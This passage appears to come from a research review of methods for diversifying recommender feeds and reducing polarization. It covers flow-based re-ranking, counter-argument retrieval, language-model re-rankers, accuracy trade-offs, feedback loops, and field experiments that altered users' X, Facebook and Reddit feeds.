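The methods so far treat each user's list separately. Flow-based methods instead choose all users' lists together so that every item gets a planned amount of exposure. Antikacioglu and Ravi (2017), in *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity*, let a system's designer set the number of recommendations each item should receive. The method has three steps:

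1. Draw a network that links each user to their top candidates.
2. Choose links so that every user gets a list of the required length and the discrepancy is as small as possible. An item with a target of 50 recommendations that receives 80 adds 30 to the discrepancy.
3. Among the solutions with the smallest discrepancy, take the one with the highest total relevance.

This is a version of the minimum-cost flow problem, which also describes how to move goods through a road network at the lowest cost, and fast algorithms exist for it. On film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, the method's recommendations were more relevant than those of other re-rankers and spread more evenly over the catalogue.

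A system can recommend every article equally often and still show nobody an opposing view. Suppose two left-wing and two right-wing users are each shown one of two articles, one from each side. Each user's relevance score is 0.9 for their own side's article and 0.6 for the other. If the designer wants each article to appear twice, showing everyone their own side's article meets the targets and gives the highest possible total relevance, 3.6, but nobody sees the other side's. If each article must instead appear once within each political group, two of the four users see an opposing article and total relevance falls to 3.0. These targets would address viewpoints, but they require political labels for users as well as articles.

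Antikacioglu and Ravi designed the method for businesses with large catalogues and say that they do not consider diversity within individual lists. The method is also harder to run on a live platform than MMR, because users' lists depend on one another and people open their feeds at different times. Wang and colleagues conclude that flow-based methods give clearer control over exposure but that the computation they require can limit their use in large real-time systems.

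### Counter-arguments, context panels and labels

A platform can also leave the recommended items in place and add other content alongside them. This content can come from outside the candidate set, whereas a re-ranker is limited to the candidates. For example, the platform might place a link below article A to a piece that disputes A's main claim, even if the recommender never retrieved that piece.

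Alatawi and colleagues cite *Out of the Echo Chamber* (Orbach, Bilu and colleagues, 2020), from IBM's Project Debater, as their example of post-processing. Orbach and colleagues wanted to find the text that answers the arguments in another text, which is harder than finding one that takes the opposite position. For example, someone reading about a breakthrough in quantum computing gains more from a post disputing that result than from a general piece sceptical of the field.

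To get reliable test data, they collected 3,685 speeches by professional debaters, each about four minutes long. Some debaters argued for a motion, such as a ban on gambling. Others usually listened to one of these speeches and recorded a reply. The task was to pick a reply to a given speech from several opposing speeches on the same motion.

| Who or what chose | All speeches | Replies with an open rebuttal | Replies without one |
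|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 86% | 92% | 76% |
| Crowd workers | 49% | 56% | 39% |
| Best automatic method in each group | 51% | 80% | 43% |
| Chance (for the automatic methods) | 31% | 25% | 30% |

The best automatic method overall compared how often words occur in the two speeches. It did well when the reply openly rebutted the original speech but much worse when the connection was implicit. The methods date from 2020, so the results are little evidence of what current language models could do. The task was also easier than the one a platform faces, because the topic and side of every speech were known in advance and a suitable reply always existed. Orbach and colleagues call their approach "a useful tool" but "not a complete solution".

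A direct rebuttal may not be the best item to add. Alatawi and colleagues report studies by the Polarization Lab at Duke University in which exposure to opposite beliefs further entrenched people in their own. Views only slightly less extreme than a person's own were more effective. On a scale from −1 to 1, a system based on these findings would show a user at 0.8 an article at 0.5 rather than one at −0.8. But the article at 0.5 is still on the user's side, so it would not raise the cross-cutting ratio. The system's designer would need a different measure of success, such as the distance between the user's position and the average item in the feed.

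A platform can also generate new content to add to the list. Wang and colleagues describe a system that maps a user's beliefs and uses a generative model to write content that is meant to nudge the user towards a more balanced picture. Such a system doesn't need a stock of suitable articles, but because the platform writes the opposing view itself, users who distrust the platform have a ready reason to dismiss that view.

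Context panels place background information, such as an encyclopedia entry, next to an item. Like warning labels, they are neither in-process nor post-processing interventions unless they recommend further items. Both mostly concern accuracy. A label on a false story does not give the reader another perspective, and many one-sided articles contain nothing false.

Users can also resist corrections. Alatawi and colleagues cite a study in which social media users responded to being fact-checked with toxic comments directed at the fact-checker, and they call the evidence on fact-checking mixed. They consider prompts to think about accuracy more promising because two studies found that such prompts reduced belief in misinformation. These results don't show that people read a wider range of views afterwards.

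### Language models as re-rankers

A platform can give a language model the candidates and describe the desired order in words instead of calculating similarities. Carraro and Bridge (2024) compared this approach with MMR and two versions of xQuAD in *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models*. The language models made lists more diverse than random reordering did, but Wang and colleagues note that the models did worse than the older methods on measures that also count relevance.

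The 2026 study by Ghasemian and colleagues is more informative about political content. It reuses data from Hosseinmardi and colleagues, whose bots replayed people's viewing histories on YouTube and recorded the top 30 sidebar suggestions after each video. Ghasemian and colleagues divided the histories into overlapping sessions of ten videos and kept those in which at least half of the videos watched, and at least five of the suggestions, concerned politics or society. This left 9,848 sessions from 97 people. The main analysis covers only the right-leaning sessions, which came from 76 people, because there were too few left-leaning ones for stable results.

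Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Qwen3.8) reordered the 30 suggestions based on titles and short summaries. Each did so with two prompts. The personalization prompt contained only the instruction to rank the suggestions by fit with the user's recent history. The constrained prompt added instructions to include diverse legitimate viewpoints where possible and to place conspiratorial or extremist videos lower. For comparison, a simpler method sorted the suggestions by their textual similarity to the history.

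The first four measures in the table give the probability that a video of the stated kind ranks above one that is not, so a random order would give 0.50. "Next video" is the suggestion most similar to what the person watched next. "Problematic" means conspiratorial or extremist. The last column is the entropy of the top ten across ideological classes.

| Ordering | Next video | Same topic | Same side | Problematic | Entropy |
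|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.51 |
| Text similarity | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Personalization, GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| Personalization, Sol | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Personalization, Qwen3.8 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| Constrained, GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Constrained, Sol | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.55 |
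| Constrained, Qwen3.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 1.43 |

The personalization prompt did not mention politics, but all three models moved videos from the user's own political side up the list, and ideological diversity fell. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also moved problematic videos up, raising their share of the top five (weighted toward higher positions) from 0.20 in YouTube's order to 0.35. Sorting by text similarity had much the same effects, so the narrowing comes from matching recommendations closely to a one-sided history and does not require a language model.

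The constrained prompt cut the problematic share of the top five to between 0.10 and 0.15. It also removed most of the relevance the models had gained over YouTube's order, though they still matched or slightly exceeded YouTube on both relevance measures. That comparison favours the constrained prompt, because YouTube does not try to rank by similarity of content. In 106 sessions, the video the person actually watched next was among the 30 suggestions. YouTube ranked it above a random alternative 70% of the time, compared with 59% for the constrained prompt. Only 18 people contributed to this test and the margins of error overlap, but the result suggests that the constraints may reduce recommendation quality more than the main results indicate.

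The effect on diversity was weaker. Entropy was higher than with the personalization prompt, but it did not differ measurably from that of YouTube's own order for any of the three models. One reason may be that the prompt told the models to prefer diverse perspectives only among similarly relevant videos, but to demote problematic videos even if they seemed relevant. Since most of the problematic content was on the far right, demoting it may also have removed that ideological class from the top ten. A prompt has no α that engineers could lower to get more diversity, so they would have to rewrite it and measure the result again.

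The results also depended on the model. Under the personalization prompt, Sol did not significantly increase exposure to problematic videos. In a separate test with a prompt that explicitly asked for partisan matching, Sol declined 590 of 600 requests. Its safeguards may also have affected the main results, but outsiders cannot check this. Neither the developer nor the model's capability explains the difference between models, because GPT-4o-mini comes from the same company as Sol, and Qwen3.8 is also a current model. A platform that switched language models could therefore change what its users see even if it kept the same prompt.

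Ghasemian and colleagues also constructed artificial sessions to test whether the models rank videos by topic or by political side. Each history covered one topic from one extreme. Each candidate video covered either the same topic from the opposite extreme or another topic from the user's side. For abortion and immigration, the models given the personalization prompt prioritized topic, which placed opposing videos near the top. For elections, a subject that overlaps with many others, the models leaned more towards the user's side. When all the candidates shared the topic, the models favoured videos that matched the history's politics. Ranking by relevance can therefore bring in opposing views, but mainly when the candidate set has few agreeing videos on the same topic.

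All these results rely on automated labels. GPT-4o-mini rated the ideology of every video, and its ratings correlated closely with human ones (0.92). Its labels for problematic content were much less reliable. In a check of 300 videos against human judgements, 62% of those the model had labelled problematic really were, and it had found 88% of the problematic ones. Two human annotators also agreed only moderately (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) before a third person settled their differences. Some of the measured reduction may therefore come from demoting strongly partisan but legitimate videos. The labels also covered only about the first ten to twelve minutes of each video, although the average video lasted 31 minutes.

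GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage as a re-ranker, since it also supplied the labels. This cannot explain the main result, because Sol and Qwen3.8 reduced problematic content more. A larger limitation is that nobody saw the reordered lists, unlike in experiments that re-rank people's live feeds. The study therefore measures what users would have been shown, not what they would have watched or believed.

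## What each kind costs in accuracy

A more varied feed usually scores lower on accuracy because it contains fewer of the items that users went on to choose. A common argument for in-process methods is that they lose less accuracy for the same gain in diversity. Joint training can adjust every score for both accuracy and diversity, while a re-ranker has to use scores from a model trained only for accuracy. *Balancing Accuracy and Diversity in Recommendations using Matrix Completion Framework* (2020) applies this reasoning to films, optimizing both goals in a single stage, and reports substantially more diversity with minimal loss of accuracy.

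The argument depends on three premises: joint training can in principle produce better lists than reordering can, engineers can find those lists in practice, and logged behaviour is the right measure of accuracy. Each premise holds only under certain conditions.

### Information that the scores have lost

A re-ranker depends on which items the recommender retrieved and, according to *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026), on their quality, diversity and scores. Engineers can enlarge the candidate set, but in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026), re-ranking 100 candidates gave fairer but less accurate results than re-ranking 20.

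The scores may also lack information that the re-ranker needs. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed classification problems in which correcting a finished model is provably much worse than training it under a constraint. Suppose a bank predicts which applicants will repay a loan, and half of them will. The bank's approval rate for good payers must be the same in each of two groups, and so must its approval rate for bad payers. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 95% of applicants, and payment history alone for 90%.

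A model trained only for accuracy can do no better than to use group membership and ignore payment history. A later correction can use only the model's yes-or-no answer and the applicant's group, which contain the same information. It can treat the groups equally only by ignoring both, so the corrected model is right half the time. A model trained to treat the groups equally would use payment history and be right 90% of the time. In such cases, the error of the model trained this way can be arbitrarily small, while the corrected model is still wrong half the time.

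The problem disappears if the original model outputs accurate probabilities. If the two predictors make their errors independently, applicants in the group that mostly repays have a 99% chance of repaying with a good history and 68% with a bad one. In the other group, the chances are 32% and under 1%. With a threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second, the bank approves exactly the applicants with a good history and is again right 90% of the time. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced this kind of correction and proved that it is optimal when the model's probabilities are the best possible.

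Real models fall short of that. Woodworth and colleagues showed that correction can fail again, even with probabilities, if the model is too simple to use both inputs. Recommenders may have a similar weakness because many compress each user into a short list of numbers. If political agreement predicts clicks slightly better than a user's interest in a subject, the compressed profile may keep the user's politics and lose that interest. A re-ranker could not recover the lost interest from the scores.

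### Goals that item scores cannot express

Joint training has its own limitation when the model scores each item separately, because diversity is a property of the whole list. Suppose training adds 0.22 to every opposing article's score, and the engineers want one opposing article in each user's top three.

| User | Agreeing articles | Opposing articles before the bonus | Opposing articles in the top three |
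|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.60, 0.58 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0 |

The bonus has the intended effect only for the first user. A post-processing rule that reserves one place in three gives every user exactly one opposing article. Recommenders that generate a list item by item can also learn this kind of goal, but with a conventional recommender, joint training and re-ranking can each produce results that the other cannot.

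### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether the failures of post-processing matter on real data. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from a US census survey, to predict outcomes such as income and health insurance coverage. Some models were ordinary, and others used pre-processing or in-process fairness methods. For each task, they took the most accurate model and set a separate threshold for each group. At every level of equality between the groups' error rates, this correction matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error.

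Cruz and Hardt attribute earlier findings against post-processing to two errors. Some studies compared methods that used different base models, so a method could look better just because its base model was better. Studies also tended to require exactly equal error rates from post-processing while allowing competing methods some inequality. To make the models comparable, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each one by choosing new thresholds that maximized its accuracy with no fairness requirement, which revealed how good its underlying scores were.

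In-process methods can still help. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model that already used a pre-processing or in-process fairness method, and setting new thresholds on those scores gave the best trade-offs.

The lesson about fair comparisons applies equally to recommenders, but the ranking of methods may differ. A classifier makes a separate decision about each person, whereas a recommender chooses which items fill a few places in a feed. Cruz and Hardt studied tables of features such as age and education, on which standard models are probably close to the best possible. Recommender data is much sparser. In the Last.fm music data used in *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026), 99.87% of possible user-item pairs have no recorded interaction. Finally, equal error rates are a different goal from a varied list.

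It is easy to repeat the first error with *FairDiverse* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark toolkit that collects 28 fairness and diversity methods for search and recommendation. On data from the games platform Steam, the top-ten lists from post-processing methods had an entropy of 4.5 to 5.4 across game categories, compared with 3.7 to 4.2 for in-process methods. But the two groups used different base models. Their accuracy figures are not comparable either, because the benchmark measures a re-ranker's accuracy against the original ranking. One re-ranker scored 0.998 on that measure, while the most accurate in-process method scored 0.320 on the ordinary measure. Xu and colleagues say that they did not aim to compare models, and they ran all the methods at default settings.

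The most direct comparison on political content is the Reddit test in which TD-VAE-CF covered both sides more evenly than a standard re-ranker. The result favours in-process methods, but it compares only one method with one re-ranker and may not hold for other pairs. Celis and colleagues' constrained bandit beat random mixing, but random mixing is a weaker form of post-processing than re-ranking by score.

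### The cost of finding a good setting

Even if joint training can reach a better list, that list can be hard to find. Woodworth and colleagues proved that finding the best non-discriminatory yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general, so they proposed an easier approximation. Training under a constraint can also be slow. One in-process method that Cruz and Hardt tested took about ten times as long to train as the model it was based on.

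Each new value of the penalty strength λ normally requires another training run. Engineers can change a re-ranker's α immediately, for all users or only some, and compare many values on the same scores. A platform that can do only five training runs but can test a hundred values of α may get a better trade-off from re-ranking, even if the best λ would outperform the best α.

Retraining for every setting is not inherent to in-process methods, however. Changing a weight in a scoring formula requires no retraining, and Chen and colleagues showed that one training run can produce several settings of a learned penalty. Their method, Cofair, aims to make recommendations independent of a user's gender. It has three parts:

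1. A shared layer learns what the recommender needs to know about each user at any setting.
2. Five small networks, called adapters, each adjust the user's profile to a different level of fairness.
3. An extra penalty discourages any user's result from becoming less fair at a stricter level.

The platform then selects an adapter when it makes recommendations. In one set of tests, moving from the loosest level to the strictest reduced the gap between men's and women's recommendations by 30% and accuracy by 5%. Judging from the reported figures for film data with a standard base model, Cofair took about 36 seconds to train, and four other in-process methods took between 135 and 1,105 seconds. These times are short because the dataset has only 6,040 users, but the ratio would matter more on a large platform. Cofair offers only the five levels chosen before training, while α can take any value.

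### What the log counts as a mistake

Researchers usually test accuracy by hiding part of the log and checking whether the recommender's list contains the items that users chose there. But clicks partly reflect exposure, which Wang and colleagues distinguish from preference. Suppose a user saw A, B and C and clicked on A and C. A new list of A, B and D then scores one hit instead of two, even if the user would have preferred D to C. The test therefore favours methods that stay close to the old recommender, whether they are in-process or post-processing.

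The test can also count the intended effect of an intervention as a loss. In *First, do no harm*, Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) designed an adjustment for users in a mental health crisis that lowers the scores of harmful items and raises those of comforting ones. In a simulation with film ratings, harmful films fell from 9.2% of the top ten to zero at the highest level of vulnerability. NDCG, an accuracy measure that gives more credit for relevant items near the top, fell from 0.220 to 0.150. Some of that drop came from removing harmful films that users had rated highly, as the adjustment was meant to do. But harmful films were already gone at a middle level of vulnerability, where NDCG was 0.162, so the only benefit of the further drop to 0.150 was more comforting films.

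Asking users gives different results from checking the log. Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, did both with members of BookCrossing, a site for exchanging books. They re-ranked the top 50 recommendations from two kinds of collaborative filtering into lists of ten. For each place on the list, their method combined a book's original rank with its rank by dissimilarity from the books already chosen. The weight on dissimilarity ranged from 0 to 90%.

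Accuracy on the logged ratings fell for both kinds of collaborative filtering as the weight on diversity rose. Ziegler and colleagues then showed 2,125 users one list each and asked them to rate the individual books and the list as a whole. Ratings of individual books also tended to fall. But for item-based filtering, which recommends books similar to those a user liked, satisfaction with the whole list rose and peaked at a weight of about 40%. At that weight, no more than three of the ten books had changed on average. At a weight of 90%, satisfaction was lower than with no re-ranking.

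The evidence is weaker than one might expect from such a well-known study. The peak was significant only at the 10% level, and diversification had no measurable effect on satisfaction with user-based filtering, which relies on people with similar tastes. The study also varied the lists by book topic, and readers who enjoy a travel book among novels may not enjoy a political column they disagree with. Still, the study shows that people can prefer a list overall even when they like its individual items less.

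*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can happen. Standard measures add up the value of every item on a list, but people usually consume only a few. In the paper's model, a user wants one type of item at a time. The recommender has the probability that the user wants each type, but cannot predict exactly which items of that type the user will like.

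Take Steck's viewer, who wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time. Suppose each film of the wanted type has an average value of 1, with values following an exponential distribution, and films of the other type are worth nothing. If the viewer watched all ten recommendations, ten romances would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, while seven romances and three action films would be worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. A viewer who watches only the best film benefits from the average value of the best of n, which is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n:

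- ten romances: 0.7 × 2.93 ≈ 2.05
- seven romances and three action films: 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × 1.83 ≈ 2.37

The mixed list is now better because a tenth romance adds little to the first nine, while the action films help on evenings when the user doesn't want a romance. No list of ten is more useful than one with seven romances and three action films, which is also the calibrated list.

The best amount of diversity depends on how the films' values are distributed. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, the best mix in a long list is about 60% romances and 40% action films. If a few films are worth far more than the rest, searching through more romances is worthwhile, and the best list is less diverse. The trade-off between diversity and accuracy therefore disappears only under certain assumptions.

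The model also gives little reason to show opposing views to users who never want them. With the same exponential values, an opposing article belongs in a list of ten only if the chance that the user wants one is above 1 in 11. Below that, including one makes the list worse even by this more realistic measure, and must be justified by something other than the user's immediate satisfaction.

For users who want some variety, Peng and colleagues' result favours methods that evaluate whole lists. A re-ranker with good probabilities can estimate the value of the best item on a list, but a recommender that scores items separately cannot account for the other items on the list.

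### Using both kinds together

Since training and re-ranking have different weaknesses, engineers can combine them. For example, Woodworth and colleagues' method trains a model under an approximate constraint on half the data, then corrects its output with the other half. The training step keeps useful information in the model, and the correction removes much of the remaining discrimination.

*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias* combined pre-processing with re-ranking. It trained the base models on percentile values instead of raw ratings, then used several re-rankers to reorder their lists. Across all the datasets and re-rankers, the combination was fairer than re-ranking alone, with comparable or better accuracy. It also worked well with small candidate lists, which reduces the accuracy lost by retrieving more items.

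Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2021), in *Combining Mitigation Treatments against Biases in Personalized Rankings*, combined pre-processing with an in-process penalty against popularity bias. Their fairness score is 1 if every item has the same chance of reaching the users who like it. For each dataset, the table shows one of the two recommenders they tested.

| Treatment | Film accuracy (NDCG) | Film fairness | Course accuracy (NDCG) | Course fairness |
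|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Balanced training examples | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Penalty | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

On the data from an online course platform, the combination improved both accuracy and fairness. On the film data it gave the best fairness, but accuracy fell by a quarter, more than the "negligible decrease" Boratto and colleagues describe. The penalty alone kept most of the accuracy on the film data, so combining treatments is not always better. Both studies concern fairness to items, so they do not show that a combination would bring more opposing views into a feed with a smaller loss of accuracy.

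### When re-ranked lists become training data

The comparisons so far measure a single round of recommendations. On a live platform, the base model also receives feedback on items it would never have shown, and this feedback can strengthen or weaken a re-ranker's correction.

In the four-article example, a re-ranker with α = 0.7 puts the opposing article D in second place. If users click on D more often than the model predicted, retraining might lower the weight on agreement from 0.4 to 0.15. D would tie with B at 0.60 and reach the top three without re-ranking. If users mostly skip D, retraining might raise the weight to 0.6. A, B and C would score 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, D would stay at 0.60, and the same re-ranker would show A, B and C. Engineers would have to lower α below about 0.64 to bring D back.

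This also affects a penalty in the training objective. With λ = 2, if the weight that best fits the log rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the learned weight would rise from 0.13 to 0.20, and D would fall from second place to a tie for third. A rule that reserves a place for an opposing article would keep D on the screen throughout, but the score gap between D and the article it replaces would double from 0.20 to 0.40.

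There is little direct evidence on which outcome is more common. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover feedback loops. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated retraining using Amazon shopping data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Individual users bought a wider range of products over time, but purchases as a whole became concentrated on a few popular items. A platform that monitored only individual diversity would miss this concentration. The simulation compared recommendation algorithms, so it does not measure how long a re-ranker's correction lasts.

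*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a simulation that researchers could adapt to test whether a base model learns a re-ranker's correction. It runs for two simulated years and retrains the recommender every month on the interactions generated so far. A setting called the adoption rate determines how often users choose from the recommender's list of 20 items. Researchers could place a re-ranker between the scores and that list, then remove it after a year to see whether the correction persists.

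Users' preferences can change as well as the model. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, proved that a penalty can have no effect at all if the recommender ignores such changes. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but users who reject its recommendations may find them elsewhere. The recommender maximizes

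chance of a click − λ × chance of harm,

where the chance of harm is the chance that the user does not click, multiplied by the harmful share h of what the user would choose elsewhere. If h is fixed, getting more clicks is also the best way to reduce harm. The recommender therefore chooses the same list whether λ is 0 or 100.

If people's tastes move towards what they consume, the list also affects h. Suppose one list has an 80% chance of a click but leads to tastes with h = 0.35, while another has a 78% chance and leads to h = 0.25. The chance of harm is 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07 for the first and 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.055 for the second. A recommender that treats h as fixed always picks the first list, while one that accounts for the change picks the second once λ exceeds about 1.3. Retraining after each change in taste does not solve the problem, as Chee and colleagues proved that alternating between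 choosing the best list for current tastes and updating those tastes can give arbitrarily poor results.

In a test on simulated users with profiles from real film ratings, a recommender that anticipates changes in users' tastes got more clicks and caused less harm in all five genres than one that assumed fixed tastes. For action films, the chance of a click rose from 0.778 to 0.810 and the chance of harm fell from 0.071 to 0.055. The simulated users' tastes changed exactly as the recommender assumed, so real gains would probably be smaller.

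The finding that λ has no effect holds only if the platform never shows the harmful items itself. Penalizing agreeing articles already in the feed does change the list, as the four-article example shows. But a value of either λ or a re-ranker's α that suits users' current preferences may no longer suit them after months of different recommendations.

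## What happened when real feeds were changed

Field experiments can show how people feel after weeks with a different feed, which logged clicks and simulated users cannot. Researchers give a random group of real users an altered feed and compare them with users whose feed stays the same. Most published experiments either change the list a platform has delivered, which is post-processing, or switch users between a platform's existing feeds.

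Some experiments move hostile posts, whichever side wrote them, while others add posts from the other side. So evidence that less hostility improves feelings doesn't show that adding opposing views would.

### Moving hostile posts on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans without the platform's cooperation. They posted a draft that November, and *Science* published the final version a year later as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that worked as follows:

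1. When a participant opened X's "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties.
3. The server counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.
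4. It rearranged the feed and sent it back to the browser, which added about three seconds when the feed first loaded.

The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days while the researchers measured a baseline, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts so far down that participants had to keep scrolling to reach them. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the reader's politics. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Both changes are third-party post-processing because the extension didn't change X's scores.

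The table gives the difference between treated participants and their control group. All four measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, survey afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

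Two points of warmth correspond to about three years of the long-run rise in affective polarization in the United States. However, the 95% interval for the gain in warmth in the final survey runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The effects on anger and sadness did not last, as neither differed significantly in the final survey. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* quotes a psychologist outside the team who says the change in warmth might also fade or build up over time.

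The two experiments changed participants' feelings by similar amounts, even though they changed exposure to hostile posts by very different amounts. These posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at baseline. The first experiment cut exposure to them by 91%, while the second raised it by 23%. One possible reason is that the inserted posts were more extreme than those already in the feed, as ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports. They also all came from the participants' own side, and people may react more strongly to allies attacking the other party than to hostility in general.

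Reducing hostility can narrow a feed. Suppose a user sees 15 agreeing and 5 opposing political posts, a cross-cutting ratio of 0.25. If three posts on each side are hostile and the extension moves them too far down the feed for the user to see, 12 agreeing and 2 opposing posts remain, and the ratio falls to 0.14. The user might feel warmer towards the other party while seeing fewer of its posts. The experiment is good evidence about affective polarization, but it did not test a remedy for filter bubbles.

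### Six months on three platforms

A larger, longer experiment tested several kinds of re-ranking. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users between September 2024 and February 2025. They analysed data from 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to a control group or one of five ranking algorithms. Three of the algorithms came from a competition among researchers.

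An extension again intercepted each feed, and a server reordered posts, removed some or added new ones. The control group's feeds went through the same server unchanged, with the same delay, so slower loading cannot explain the differences. All five algorithms used language models, either to find constructive or "bridging" content, which people on both sides might value, or to match added news to a user's interests.

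The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk where p < 0.05. A negative number means less affective polarization in the third column and worse experiences on the platforms in the fourth.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Polarization | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves insults and outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
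| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. However, the 2.1 points are a gain in warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points also include a loss of warmth towards people's own party, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5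 points.

The polarization result is also less secure than the size of the study suggests. The pooled reduction in polarization is significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, and it was one of ten main outcomes that Stray and colleagues had registered in advance. If there were no real change in any of ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one passing the 5% threshold would be about 40%. All five estimates point towards less polarization, but they rely on the same control group, so a chance fluctuation in that group would shift all five in the same direction.

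The researchers found no effect on several outcomes that might be expected to follow from reduced polarization: well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other party's support for it. Knowledge of current events did not improve either, even among people whose feeds contained added news. However, general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

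Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, a decline of 0.038 standard deviations. The questions covered meaningful connections, learning something useful, being negatively affected by something and seeing content that was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but note that news is often negative and that content contradicting people's preconceptions can be unpleasant. The replacement posts also came from accounts that users had not chosen to follow, and may have displaced posts they valued.

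The choice of post-processing method may therefore matter. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" algorithm reduced polarization about as much as Add News did but had no significant effect on experience. It only reorders posts, so every post from a friend or favourite account stays somewhere in the feed. The evidence is only suggestive, because the differences between algorithms are small and the two versions of Uprank Bridging were not statistically distinguishable.

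The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, 17,095 installed the extension, and only 3,739 of those in the study completed the last survey. Drop-out rates were similar in the treatment and control groups, so the comparison remains fair, but people who keep such an extension for months may not be typical users. The extension also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Nor could the experiment show what might happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and authors began to write for the new ranking.

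### Switching the algorithm on and off

X also lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment without X's help (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). They asked participants which feed they normally used, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three quarters had normally used the algorithmic feed, X's default.

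This design contains two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of switching it off for people who had used the algorithmic feed. The table gives both effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk where p < 0.05. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative or pro-Kremlin views, or more polarization.

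| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Seven weeks on the algorithmic feed shifted users' views on policy and current events to the right. For example, 41% of those who switched to it expressed an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample is too small to test this reliably.

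Switching the algorithm off did not move views back to the left. The switch-off experiment was about three times as large as the other, so a lack of data doesn't explain this. Judging from the reported p-value, the margin of error around the experiment's overall estimate is about 0.04 either way, small enough to detect a reversal of 0.12.

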